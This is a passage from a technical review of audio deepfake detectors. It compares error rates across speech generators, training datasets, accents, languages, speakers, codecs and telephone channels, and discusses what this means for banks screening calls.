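| AAC, 128 kbps | 31.8 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
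| MP3, 64 kbps | 48.4 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| White noise, strong | 17.4 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 61.2 | 27.9 | 52.5 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| White noise, weak | 18.3 | 44.5 | 36.2 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 49.8 | 68.9 | 59.0 |
| Background voices | 25.7 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 33.0 | 46.3 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Resampled to 8 kHz and back | 29.5 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 34.3 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 42.0 | 59.1 |
| Resampled at 16 kHz (control) | 27.1 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 39.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
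| 10% faster | 26.1 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| 10% slower | 30.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Volume evened out | 28.5 | 42.0 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 56.7 |

Strong noise improved the results of several detectors. RawNet2 went from chance performance to an EER of 27.9%. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but they added noise only to the synthetic clips. A detector that classifies any noisy recording as synthetic would therefore seem to improve, and one that associates noise with real speech would seem to get worse, as Wav2Vec2-DF did. Neither change is good evidence of how well the detector recognises synthetic speech in a noisy call.

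The MP3 result for AST has the same problem. Compression may have erased the traces AST relied on, as the researchers suggest. But if MP3 compression makes AST score all speech as more real, compressing the real clips too would have shifted both sets of scores and left the EER closer to its value without compression.

This fault also affects the overall figures, because about 91% of the synthetic clips had been processed. The unprocessed clips are a fairer test, and the best EER on them was 26.7%, so the main finding still holds.

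A smaller concern is that all the real English clips came from one collection of audiobooks and all the real Spanish clips from one collection of parliamentary speech, so the detectors may have reacted partly to the recordings rather than to synthesis. The study also tested no commercial detectors. It shows how downloadable research detectors perform on newer fakes, which is a narrower finding than the paper's remarks about current detectors in general.

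#### Different weaknesses in each detector

A single EER for speech from several generators can hide large differences between them. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore tested eight detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019, on one generator at a time. The paper counts 17 kinds of fake voice, although its results list 15: six text-to-speech systems and nine waveform generators that rebuilt real recordings.

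The text-to-speech results include the lowest EER of any detector, as well as figures for XLSR-Conformer+TCM, which ranked first overall in the study, and RawBMamba, which ranked sixth.

| Generator | Lowest EER | XLSR-Conformer+TCM | RawBMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-TTS | 2.31% | 3.49% | 23.07% |
| FastSpeech2 | 2.58% | 30.34% | 49.16% |
| YourTTS | 5.46% | 9.59% | 34.22% |
| Matcha-TTS | 24.29% | 43.89% | 24.29% |
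| MaskGCT | 24.94% | 27.00% | 65.18% |
| FireRedTTS-1S | 30.86% | 30.86% | 71.25% |

The lowest EERs make the detectors look better than they would be in practice, because a bank would have to know which generator the attacker had used to pick the best detector for the call. Each of the eight detectors had an EER above 43% on at least one of these generators.

Stages of synthesis before waveform generation also leave traces that detectors can pick up. Grad-TTS, FastSpeech2 and Matcha-TTS all generated waveforms with HiFi-GAN, yet the equal error rate (EER) of the detector XLSR-Conformer+TCM ranged from 3.49% to 43.89% across them. However, the three systems used their default voices, so differences between the voices may account for some of the variation.

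MaskGCT and FireRedTTS-1S both generate speech from codec tokens. Mao and colleagues argue that such systems leave fewer artifacts, which would make their speech harder to detect. But the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which predates this kind of generator, so their training data contained no examples of its artifacts. The study did not retrain the detectors on speech from these generators, which is the only way to separate the two explanations for the missed detections.

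### What broader training data changes

Retraining can greatly reduce a detector's error rate even when its design stays the same. Selvarajan and colleagues cite results from SpeechFake, a collection built with about 40 generation tools. On SpeechFake's test set, a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST had an EER of 23.78% after training on ASVspoof 2019, but 3.54% after training on SpeechFake. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *AUDETER* that training on their collection of 3 million clips cut error rates on other collections by 44% to 52%.

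Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) takes this approach much further. The team trained a detector with a conventional design and 590 million parameters on 14 public deepfake collections and five more collections of real speech. In every round of training, they used the same number of clips from each labelled generator so that the largest collections wouldn't dominate. They also distorted about half of the clips with noise, echo, codecs or simulated transmission faults.

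They tested it on the 14 collections of a public leaderboard that *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) set up to compare detectors. The leaderboard ranks detectors by pooled EER, which applies a single threshold to all the collections and is stricter than an average of their separate EERs. A detector from the company Whispeak, for instance, has an average EER of 3.17% but a pooled EER of 8.06%, because a threshold that suits one collection doesn't suit another.

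Teffic-Audio's pooled EER was 1.45%, the lowest among the public systems at the time. The researchers also measured what each part of the training contributed:

| Training | Pooled EER | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the deepfake collections, merged | 7.2% | 19.7% | 1.4% |
| With balanced sampling | 6.5% | 17.8% | 1.2% |
| With more real speech as well | 5.4% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
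| With varied distortions as well | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The In-the-Wild column is the most informative because the training data did not include that collection. Merging the deepfake collections lowered its EER to 1.4%. The later steps had little further effect there but a large effect on ASVspoof 5, where many clips had passed through codecs.

With the same training, Amphion Team's version of AASIST had an EER of 2.2% on In-the-Wild, compared with 43.0% for the version on the leaderboard. Because AASIST has only about 300,000 parameters, this strongly supports Müller and colleagues' view that the fakes in that collection are different rather than hard to detect.

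A detector's size still matters when it has to handle all the data at once. The retrained AASIST had a pooled EER of 15.7%, and its EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 0.8% to 16.2%. Teffic-Audio had a pooled EER of 4.7% when the researchers kept only three of its 24 main layers.

The leaderboard is only partly a test on unseen material. According to the team's list, ten of the 14 test collections also supplied training data, although several of those, including ASVspoof 5, use different generators for training and testing. Teffic-Audio's EERs on the other four (In-the-Wild, SONAR and two from ASVspoof 2021) ranged from 0.25% to 2.04%, which suggests that the detector did not simply memorise the test collections. But its training data contained speech from dozens of generators, many of them newer than In-the-Wild, so these four collections may have contained little that was new to it.

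### Commercial detectors

#### ARCAS 290M

Neural Defend, the company behind ARCAS 290M, tested its detector on ten public collections with 5.6 million recordings in all. Selvarajan and colleagues used one fixed version of the detector and did not adjust it for any collection. These are some of the results, with the miss and false alarm rates measured at the company's own threshold:

| Collection | What the fakes are | EER | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
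|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechFake | Speech from 31 generators | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.42% |
| ShiftySpeech | Mostly real speech rebuilt by waveform generators | 0.94% | 0.67% | 1.17% |
| CodecFake+, one part | Speech from 17 generators that use codec tokens | 1.62% | 0.21% | 1.85% |
| ML-ITW | Deepfakes found on social media | 11.05% | 21.16% | 4.26% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | Mostly real recordings with some words replaced | 5.61% | 18.54% | 0.00% |

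The first three EERs are far below any in Sharma and Wang's study, and below 2.31%, the lowest that Mao and colleagues found for a text-to-speech system. But the company doesn't say in the main text of its report what ARCAS was trained on. Although the detector wasn't adjusted during the tests, it may have been trained earlier on speech from the same generators, or on the public training parts of the same collections.

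ML-ITW is closer to what a fraudster might send, because nobody knows which generators made its fakes. ARCAS missed about a fifth of them. Compression, music and editing on social media may explain much of this, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar generators. Lowering the threshold would recover few of the misses, because half of them scored 0.007 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means synthetic.

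ARCAS also struggled when only part of a recording was fake. In LlamaPartialSpoof, it detected 99.97% of wholly synthetic clips but only 4% of clips that were less than a tenth synthetic. A caller using a voice clone produces entirely synthetic speech, so this weakness matters more for recorded evidence, such as a recording of a customer's consent with one word changed.

In another test, ARCAS caught 31% to 37% of recordings in which editing software had replaced a single word. It caught all of them when the whole recording had also passed through the software's neural codec, so it was evidently reacting to the codec rather than the changed word. Genuine speech can also carry traces of a codec. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that a common wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector often mistook genuine speech for synthetic speech after processing by neural codecs or speech-enhancement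 software.

#### The Podonos benchmark

Vendors usually test their own detectors, so an outside comparison is valuable. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, published its first results in May 2026. Its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* says that every vendor advertises about 99% accuracy on a test set that the vendor controls. Podonos' own test has 4,524 English clips, half of them real, in six file formats, and the company keeps the correct answers private.

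Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, the second set of results, covers 16 detectors, including these:

| Detector | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Whispeak | 97.70% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Aurigin AI | 96.75% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| Wav2Vec2, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 62.89% | 13.4% | 60.8% |
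| AST, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 56.83% | 69.0% | 17.4% |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% |

In Podonos's benchmark, four commercial detectors were more than 95% accurate, while all nine open-source detectors scored between 47.6% and 62.9%. By October, 13 of 28 systems had passed 95%, with ARCAS first at 99.93%, and an open model had also passed 95%. Podonos measures errors at each detector's own threshold and deliberately leaves out the equal error rate (EER).

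The test is not fully independent of the vendors. *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, Podonos' technical description of the project, lists about 25 generators, including Resemble AI's Chatterbox. Resemble AI had the highest score in the first two rounds, and it could have trained its detector on unlimited Chatterbox output. It has also used Podonos to evaluate a version of Chatterbox.

The real clips come from VCTK, LJSpeech and LibriTTS, three public collections that developers often use for training. A detector trained on those recordings, or others like them, can more easily recognise them as real. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, audited 39 collections and found so much overlap in their real speech that tests across collections are less independent than they seem.

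The audio may not have been new either. DFBench's older leaderboard, *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, has exactly 4,524 clips in the same six formats, and its audio was online by September 2025. If the two sets are the same, vendors could have studied the clips for months before Podonos published anything, even without the answers.

The older leaderboard is also evidence against the claim that open detectors fail. Resemble AI leads with 96.7%, but a simple classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0 scores 90.6%, and even the oldest designs reach about 70%. If the audio is the same, much of the gap in Podonos' early results came from its choice of open detectors, many of which were trained on ASVspoof 2019.

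### How both sets of results can be true

Speech from the generators that defeated older detectors contains detectable traces. No detector in Sharma and Wang's study had an EER below 41% on Seed-VC, but ARCAS had an EER of 0.20% on more than 160,000 Seed-VC clips from SpeechFake. The lowest EER on MaskGCT in Mao and colleagues' study was 24.94%, but ARCAS detected every MaskGCT clip in CodecFake+. ARCAS was tested on different clips from the older detectors, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of clips alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

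Some generators are probably also harder to detect. Among Mao and colleagues' detectors, the lowest EER was 25.92% on BigVGAN, which rebuilds speech with few faults, compared with 0.57% on the older MelGAN. ARCAS was also weakest on BigVGAN in SpeechFake. It caught 95% of the BigVGAN clips, but they accounted for 635 of its 665 misses.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the detector or the generator was newer. Sharma and Wang tested detectors trained mostly on older fakes against generators from 2023 to 2025. Teffic-Audio and ARCAS appeared in the second half of 2026, when their developers could already have trained on examples from most of the generators in their tests. SpeechFake, which includes Seed-VC, has a public training set that Teffic-Audio's developers used. The Teffic-Audio and ARCAS results show that a detector can learn to recognise a generator once examples are available,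 but not how well it would perform on a generator released after the detector.

Tests that leave a generator out of training give a better idea of how detectors handle unseen generators. In one such test, cited by Selvarajan and colleagues, ShiftySpeech trained a detector on several waveform generators and held one back each time. The detector's average EER was between 13.6% and 14.8%. That detector learned from far less varied data than Teffic-Audio, so a current commercial product might do considerably better. Checking this would require a generator that appeared after the vendor had finished training, and none of these studies reports such a test of a commercial detector.

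## Detection across accents, languages and speakers

Unlike a new speech generator, a new accent, language or speaker changes the real speech as well as the fakes, so a detector may start flagging honest customers in addition to missing cloned voices.

### How an unfamiliar voice can mislead a detector

Suppose a bank's detector was trained mostly on Americans speaking English. A customer with a Scottish accent says the same words with different vowels and rhythm. A customer speaking Spanish uses some sounds that may be missing from the training data. A new customer from Ohio has a familiar accent and language, but a voice that is not in the training data.

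The detector may have learned to treat American pronunciation as a sign of real speech, in which case it rates the Scottish customer's voice as more likely to be fake. If nearly all the fakes in the training data had American accents, the detector might instead treat a Scottish accent as a sign of real speech and pass a clone that imitates one.

Gaps in the training data can cause the same errors with languages. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MLAAD, a collection that has synthetic speech in many languages but no real speech, so developers have to add real speech from elsewhere. If the added speech leaves out Polish, say, the detector can learn to treat Polish itself as a sign of synthesis and flag real Polish speakers.

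*Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) explains that many datasets contain fakes of some people but none of those people's real speech. A detector can then do well on them by recognising the speaker. It might flag a new customer's real speech because it resembles one of the cloned voices, and pass a clone of someone who was not in its training data.

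These shifts usually occur together. A Spanish-speaking customer, for example, is also a new speaker and probably uses a different phone. Researchers can attribute an error to one shift only if they hold the others constant, which few studies do.

### False alarms for different accents

Few studies directly measure how accents affect detection. *DeepFense* (2026) compared detectors' fairness across languages, genders and levels of audio quality, but not accents. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* notes that accent and dialect can expose systematic weaknesses, but that conventional approaches largely ignore them.

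The best evidence comes from *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024), which tested six detectors on real English speech from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. For each of five accents, it used 4,900 clips from women and 8,100 from men, all in their twenties.

The thresholds were fixed in advance on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives false alarm rates for the most accurate detector, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. On ASVspoof 2019, this detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of real speech and missed 0.23% of fakes at the "strict" threshold. At the "lenient" threshold, which flags less speech, it missed 8% of fakes.

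| Accent | Women, strict | Men, strict | Women, lenient | Men, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| US | 29.3% | 27.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| British | 33.9% | 26.8% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 21.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 55.1% | 27.5% | 6.8% |

Speakers with South Asian accents had the highest false alarm rate in every column. At the lenient threshold, the detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the clips from South Asian women, about 12 times the rate for American women.

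Accent can't explain all of this, though. Even the lowest rate at the strict threshold is more than 90 times the 0.23% on ASVspoof 2019, so the change from studio recordings to volunteers' own microphones probably caused much of the increase. Oddly, Australian men had the lowest false alarm rate of any group of men at the strict threshold, while Australian women had the second-highest rate among women.

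A few unusual speakers or microphones could produce that pattern, because the sample sizes are counts of clips and one volunteer can contribute many. Yadav and colleagues repeated the sampling five times, got nearly the same rates and concluded that demographics explained the differences. But they drew every sample from the same pool of volunteers, so the repeats can't show whether the result would hold for other Australian women.

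Four of the other five detectors flagged at least 80% of the clips in every accent group at the strict threshold, so their results show little about differences between accents. All six detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. Detectors with broader training have much lower error rates on other tests, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current commercial product flags people with a given accent.

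The study also doesn't measure false alarms for non-native speakers. Many people with South Asian accents grew up speaking English, and the labels don't separate them from people who learned it later. *AUDDT* reports 96% accuracy on HABLA, which it describes as a collection of accented English, but HABLA is in Spanish (Huang, Gu and colleagues, *SpeechFake*, 2025).

#### Age and stuttering

Yadav and colleagues found large gaps between other groups too. At the lenient threshold, the same detector flagged 12.8% of clips from American teenage girls but only 0.6% from American women in their sixties. It also flagged 25% of 21,855 clips of people who stutter. Those clips came from podcasts, and the researchers had no fluent speech from the same podcasts for comparison, so the recordings, rather than the stuttering, may have caused some of the false alarms.

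Misses can differ between groups as well. *SCDF* (2025) found that detectors were less likely to identify synthetic speech when it imitated older people.

#### An example of unequal harm

Suppose a bank uses the same detection threshold for every caller, and its detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers with one accent and 8% of those with another. If 10,000 genuine callers from each group phone the bank, the detector will wrongly flag 200 people in the first group and 800 in the second.

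The bank might not notice this from its overall false alarm rate, which would be 5%. If the second group made up only a tenth of its callers, the overall rate would be 2.6%, close to the first group's rate.

A flag is also weaker evidence against someone in the second group. Suppose each group also receives ten deepfake calls and the detector catches nine of them. In the first group, 9 of the 209 flagged calls are fake, or about 4%, compared with 9 of 809, or about 1%, in the second. A bank that froze accounts after every flag would stop the same number of frauds in each group but lock out four times as many honest customers in the second.

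Giving the second group a more lenient threshold would reduce its false alarms. But the bank would have to guess each caller's accent, and a criminal could exploit the lenient threshold by imitating the second group's accent. According to *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), researchers had not yet studied adjusting thresholds after training as a way to make deepfake detectors fairer.

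### New speakers

If individual voices affect the accent results, it matters how well detectors handle people they have never heard. Huang and colleagues tested this with a single speech generator, Tortoise. They trained AASIST on real speech from 100 people and synthetic speech in ten voices, then changed the speakers:

| Real speakers | Synthetic voices | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.06% |
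| New | Familiar | 0.01% |
| Familiar | New | 0.64% |
| New | New | 0.43% |

The detector's equal error rate (EER) rose with new synthetic voices but not with new real speakers, and it stayed below 1%. The detector had probably memorised something about the synthetic voices it was trained on.

Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TwinShift*, ran a pilot study that changed the generator as well. They trained four detectors on fakes from one generator, F5-TTS, and tested them on that generator and on another, HierSpeech++. These are the average EERs:

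| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar generator | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| New generator | 39.6% | 54.8% |

The new generator caused most of the increase in EER. New speakers added about 4 percentage points with the familiar generator, but 15 with the new one. Without the familiar generator's traces, a detector's scores may depend more on what it learned about voices. However, the pilot used only 50 speakers for each class. The held-out speakers supplied only synthetic speech, so the pilot measures how well detectors catch clones of new people, but not how often they wrongly flag real speech from new customers.

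The main TwinShift benchmark has six sets of recordings, each with its own generator and speakers, so it doesn't separate the effect of a new generator from that of new speakers. The researchers trained the four detectors on one set at a time and tested them on all six. The detectors' EERs were below 5% on the set they had trained on and ranged from 0.05% to 98% on the others.

The source of the real speech may explain much of that range. Three of the six sets took their real speech from the same two collections, though from different people. When a detector trained on one of these three sets was tested on another, its EER never exceeded 17%, even though the speakers and generator were new. In the other combinations of training and test sets, about three-quarters of the EERs were above 40%. The recordings may not be the whole explanation, because the three sets also used similar kinds of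 generator, with preset voices. But a change of speakers and generator can't by itself explain the high EERs.

### New languages

Early results across languages were encouraging. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024), which introduced the SONAR benchmark, tested detectors built on pretrained speech models. Detectors trained to spot fakes using only English still performed well in other languages. The paper concludes that the realism of synthetic speech matters more than its language.

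Huang and colleagues later ran a more controlled test. They trained two detectors on English and Chinese, then tested them on 46 languages, using only generators that had appeared in training. These are some of the EERs after 50 passes through the training data:

| Test language | AASIST alone | wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| English (familiar) | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (familiar) | 3.48% | 0.29% |
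| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 less common languages combined | 4.93% | 0.23% |

This supports the SONAR finding. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in this test had learned from many languages beforehand, which Huang and colleagues think is why it performed so much better. But it needed long training. After 20 passes through the training data, its EER was 0.27% on English but still about 12% on French and Hindi, so a developer who tested only on English might have stopped training too early.

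#### XMAD-Bench

The results from XMAD-Bench look far worse. Ciobanu and colleagues collected 669 hours of speech, half real and half synthetic, in Arabic, English, German, Mandarin, Romanian, Russian and Spanish. They trained six detectors on each language and tested them twice, first on similar material and then on material from a different domain. The three detectors below had EERs of 0.33% or less in every language on the first test. On the second, their EERs were:

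| Language | ResNet-50 | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 68.5% | 25.8% | 37.7% |
| English | 45.5% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| German | 2.2% | 3.7% | 16.4% |
| Mandarin | 20.5% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| Romanian | 13.8% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
| Russian | 69.1% | 35.7% | 2.2% |
| Spanish | 4.1% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

A change of language can't have caused these failures, because each detector was trained and tested on a single language. The speakers, the generators and the source of the real speech all changed together between training and testing. The Russian detectors, for example, were trained on volunteers' recordings and tested on audiobooks read by three people, with fakes from a different combination of generators. The generators also varied from one language to the next, so the table doesn't show that fakes are harder to detect in Arabic than in Spanish.

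In a separate test, the researchers trained detectors on five of the languages and tested them on two others, English and Mandarin. When the other conditions stayed similar, wav2vec 2.0 had an EER of 0.01% and Whisper 0.24%. When the domain changed too, the EERs rose to 11.8% and 17.8%. Ciobanu and colleagues conclude that the change of language had little effect by itself.

Some of the XMAD-Bench failures come from a badly placed threshold. Whisper misclassified about a quarter of the Romanian clips, even though its EER on them was only 2.2%. Detectors also made different kinds of errors. On Arabic, the AST detector flagged many real clips as fake, while ResNet-18 flagged real clips and also missed fakes.

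#### Evidence that language still matters

Other work is less reassuring. *The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio* (2024) found that a detector trained on English had an EER 3.7 percentage points higher on Chinese than on English. But the real speech in the two languages came from different collections, so differences between the recordings may explain part of the gap. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the features in pretrained speech models reveal which language someone is speaking, and that detectors do worst on languages far from those in training. Removing this language information lowered the EER for all six speech models tested.

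In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 public detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, using one fixed threshold for each detector. Detection rates varied widely by language, even for speech from the same generator. On speech from a generator called Piper, the detector AASIST3 caught 99.9% of the Danish clips but 0.2% of the Welsh ones, while the detector Nes2Net caught 0.1% of the Danish clips and 97.3% of the Welsh ones.

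Borodin and colleagues present such gaps as direct evidence that language has an independent effect on detection. But they used each generator's default voice for each language, so the speaker probably changed along with the language. Seven of the 11 detectors also caught fewer than 14% of the English fakes, which suggests that unfamiliar generators are a larger problem. Ten of the 11 did slightly better on languages with little recorded speech than on all 66 languages together, although Borodin and colleagues report that several did worse.

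The collection contains no real speech, so the test measures only how many fakes each detector misses. AASIST3 caught the most, 90% on average, but at the same threshold it wrongly flagged about 41% of the real speech in the collections used to set that threshold. Selvarajan and colleagues report that the commercial detector ARCAS caught nearly all the synthetic speech in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but a bank in India would also need to know how often it flags real speakers of those languages.

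Borodin and colleagues argue that adding real speech from existing collections wouldn't be a sufficient test, because a detector could tell the real speech from the fakes by their recording conditions. They recommend collecting real speech that matches the fakes in language, speaker, text and channel.

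## Detection after codecs, telephone lines and replay

A caller's speech may pass through noise suppression, several codecs and a telephone network before it reaches a bank's detector. A fraudster may also play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker instead of feeding the file straight into the call. Each of these steps can erase traces of synthesis, and some leave new traces on real speech.

### What a codec removes

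The simplest problem is that a traditional telephone line carries only roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and much of the energy in an "s" lies above that range. One of the detectors that Staněk and colleagues examined reacted mainly to faults in such consonants, so it would lose much of its evidence on a phone line.

Codecs also discard fine detail within the frequencies they keep. G.711, a codec used on landlines, rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. Many mobile codecs instead encode each short stretch of speech as a filter, which represents the shape of the throat and mouth, and a signal to pass through it. The receiving phone rebuilds the sound from the filter and signal. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) suggests that such codecs may suppress a deepfake's artifacts as if they were noise.

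A third loss is phase, which is where each frequency is in its cycle at a given moment. Two tones at 200 and 400 hertz sound much the same whether or not their peaks coincide, so a codec can save space by reproducing phase inaccurately. This may remove any clues in the phase that a waveform is synthetic.

Words survive telephone codecs much better than the evidence of synthesis does. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes telephone versions of Podonos's test clips. Across five narrowband codecs, a speech recogniser's word error rate was only 4.4% to 11.0%, measured against its transcripts of the clean clips. A voice agent could therefore follow a clone's instructions over a line that had removed much of the evidence of synthesis. Podonos had published no detector results for the telephone versions by late October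 2026.

### Traces that survive a telephone line

*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) compared 36 measurements of real and synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019. Only four differed by a large margin, and all four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth. Its average frequency was 666 hertz in real speech and 553 hertz in synthetic speech, both well inside the telephone band.

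To see how much of such a gap a codec uses up, they calculated

loss = |shift caused by the codec| / |average for real speech − average for fakes|

The gap here is 113 hertz, so a codec that moved the average by 11 hertz would cause a loss of about 10%. For most measurements, MP3 and AAC caused losses of 1% to 10%, compared with 13% to 51% for G.711.

The researchers then trained three detectors on clean speech and tested them on ASVspoof 2021, which sends real and synthetic speech through the same channels:

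| Channel | AASIST | Four first-formant measurements | All 36 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 23.7% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| G.722, wideband | 26.0% | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Opus, wideband | 36.8% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| G.711 A-law | 23.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| G.711 μ-law | 24.5% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| GSM, mobile | 35.8% | 22.3% | 24.1% |
| Telephone network, end to end | 46.7% | 21.6% | 31.1% |

The channel hardly affected the detector that used only the first formant. But its EER was above 21%, so it could at best support another detector, for instance by giving a fraud investigator a physical reason to doubt a recording. The fakes it was tested on are also old, and newer generators may imitate this resonance better.

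AASIST worked on speech encoded with G.711 but not with GSM, although both codecs use 8,000 samples per second. The way the codec rebuilt the speech affected this detector more than the missing high frequencies did.

AASIST had an EER of 23.7% without any codec, compared with 1.73% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute the increase to unfamiliar attacks, but both test sets use the same 13 attacks. Something else about the recordings or the experiment must have raised the error rate, so the differences between channels are more informative than AASIST's absolute error rates.

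Lost bandwidth can still make other detectors fail. *SONAR* (2025), unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, reports that its detector's EER rose from about 6% to about 50% as the sampling rate fell from 16,000 to 4,000 samples per second. The lowest rate keeps only sound below 2,000 hertz, a narrower band than a phone line carries. Further training on speech with the same reduced bandwidth restored most of the accuracy.

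### Training on compressed speech

In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) compressed both real and synthetic speech, which the MP3 test in *VoxENES 2026* did not do. They applied six codecs from mobile and internet calls to 2,000 real and 2,000 synthetic clips. Compression raised the average EER of three standard detectors by 5.3 percentage points.

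Training on compressed speech removed most of the loss. Three detectors that the researchers designed lost an average of 2.33 points when trained on clean speech and essentially nothing when trained on compressed speech. But the training and the test used the same six codecs and clips from the same collections, so a bank could expect less protection against a codec that its detector wasn't trained on.

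ARCAS, a commercial detector, did much better in absolute terms. Selvarajan and colleagues broke down its ASVspoof 5 results by channel and found an EER between 0.03% and 0.35% in all 12 conditions. The EER was 0.13% on a narrowband mobile codec and 0.10% on speech sent through real devices by cable or Bluetooth. ARCAS's training data may have included similar codecs, but the results show that a phone codec doesn't necessarily erase every trace a detector can use.

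### Packet loss, noise suppression and repeated encoding

Internet and modern mobile calls send speech in packets, some of which never arrive. The receiving software fills each gap with audio estimated from the speech just before it. With 20-millisecond packets and 5% loss, it would fill in two or three of the 50 packets in every second. According to *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework*, these estimates follow typical speech patterns and so smooth away signs of synthesis. In Shi and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on clean speech generally got worse as packet loss rose to 20%, while those trained on processed speech stayed stable.

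Noise suppression is harder to simulate because companies rarely publish what their software does. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore sent speech through real services such as Zoom. Their roughly 600-hour dataset pairs clips from before and after transmission, and its test set includes services absent from the training data.

Cleaning up a recording can make deepfake detection more or less reliable. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that running noisy or MP3-compressed clips through Adobe's speech enhancement tool made detection more reliable. But *AUDDT* found that enhancement can make real speech look synthetic, so a bank would need to test its own detector with the software its customers use.

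Even a simple change in loudness can cause false alarms. Staněk and colleagues made the loud parts of recordings quieter and then amplified everything, which flattened the speech and raised the background noise, much as poor compression can. With thresholds fixed beforehand, false alarm rates rose from about 4–5% to between 8.38% and 11.93%, while miss rates stayed fairly stable. Most of the extra errors would therefore involve flagging honest callers as fake.

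Audio may also go through several codecs in turn, as when someone downloads an MP3 and sends it through a messaging app. ARCAS had its highest EER, 0.35%, on speech compressed with MP3 and then with the neural codec EnCodec. This was one of the 12 conditions, but it accounted for 111 of its 302 misses.

### Neural codecs as channels and as generators

In a neural codec, an encoder network converts each short slice of sound into a few tokens, which are numbered entries in a learned table. A decoder network then turns the tokens back into sound. One such codec, Mimi, uses 12.5 slices per second, so a two-second request of 48,000 samples becomes 25 slices.

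Many recent speech generators use the same decoders as neural audio codecs. A language model predicts audio tokens from text, and the decoder converts them into speech. A customer's real voice sent through a calling app and a criminal's clone might therefore come out of the same decoder with the same artifacts.

Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, built a collection to test this problem. It contains fakes from six codec-based generators, and real speech both as recorded and after passing through neural codecs. They trained two detectors, both based on XLS-R, first on ASVspoof 5 and then on the new collection alone. The ranges cover the two detectors' EERs:

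| Training data | ASVspoof 5 | New fakes and real speech as recorded | New fakes and real speech after a neural codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 8.27% to 9.07% | 31.24% to 33.09% | 41.03% to 45.33% |
| New collection | 51.63% to 68.02% | 10.00% to 10.67% | 20.65% to 22.06% |

Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 did badly on the new fakes, and even worse when the real speech had also been through a codec. Training on the new collection partly fixed this, but the detectors then did worse than chance on ASVspoof 5.

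Adding codec-based speech to a larger training set might not do the same damage. These detectors were trained only on the new collection, which had just 3,600 real training clips and fakes from four generators. Teffic-Audio was trained on many collections at once and still did well on ASVspoof 5.

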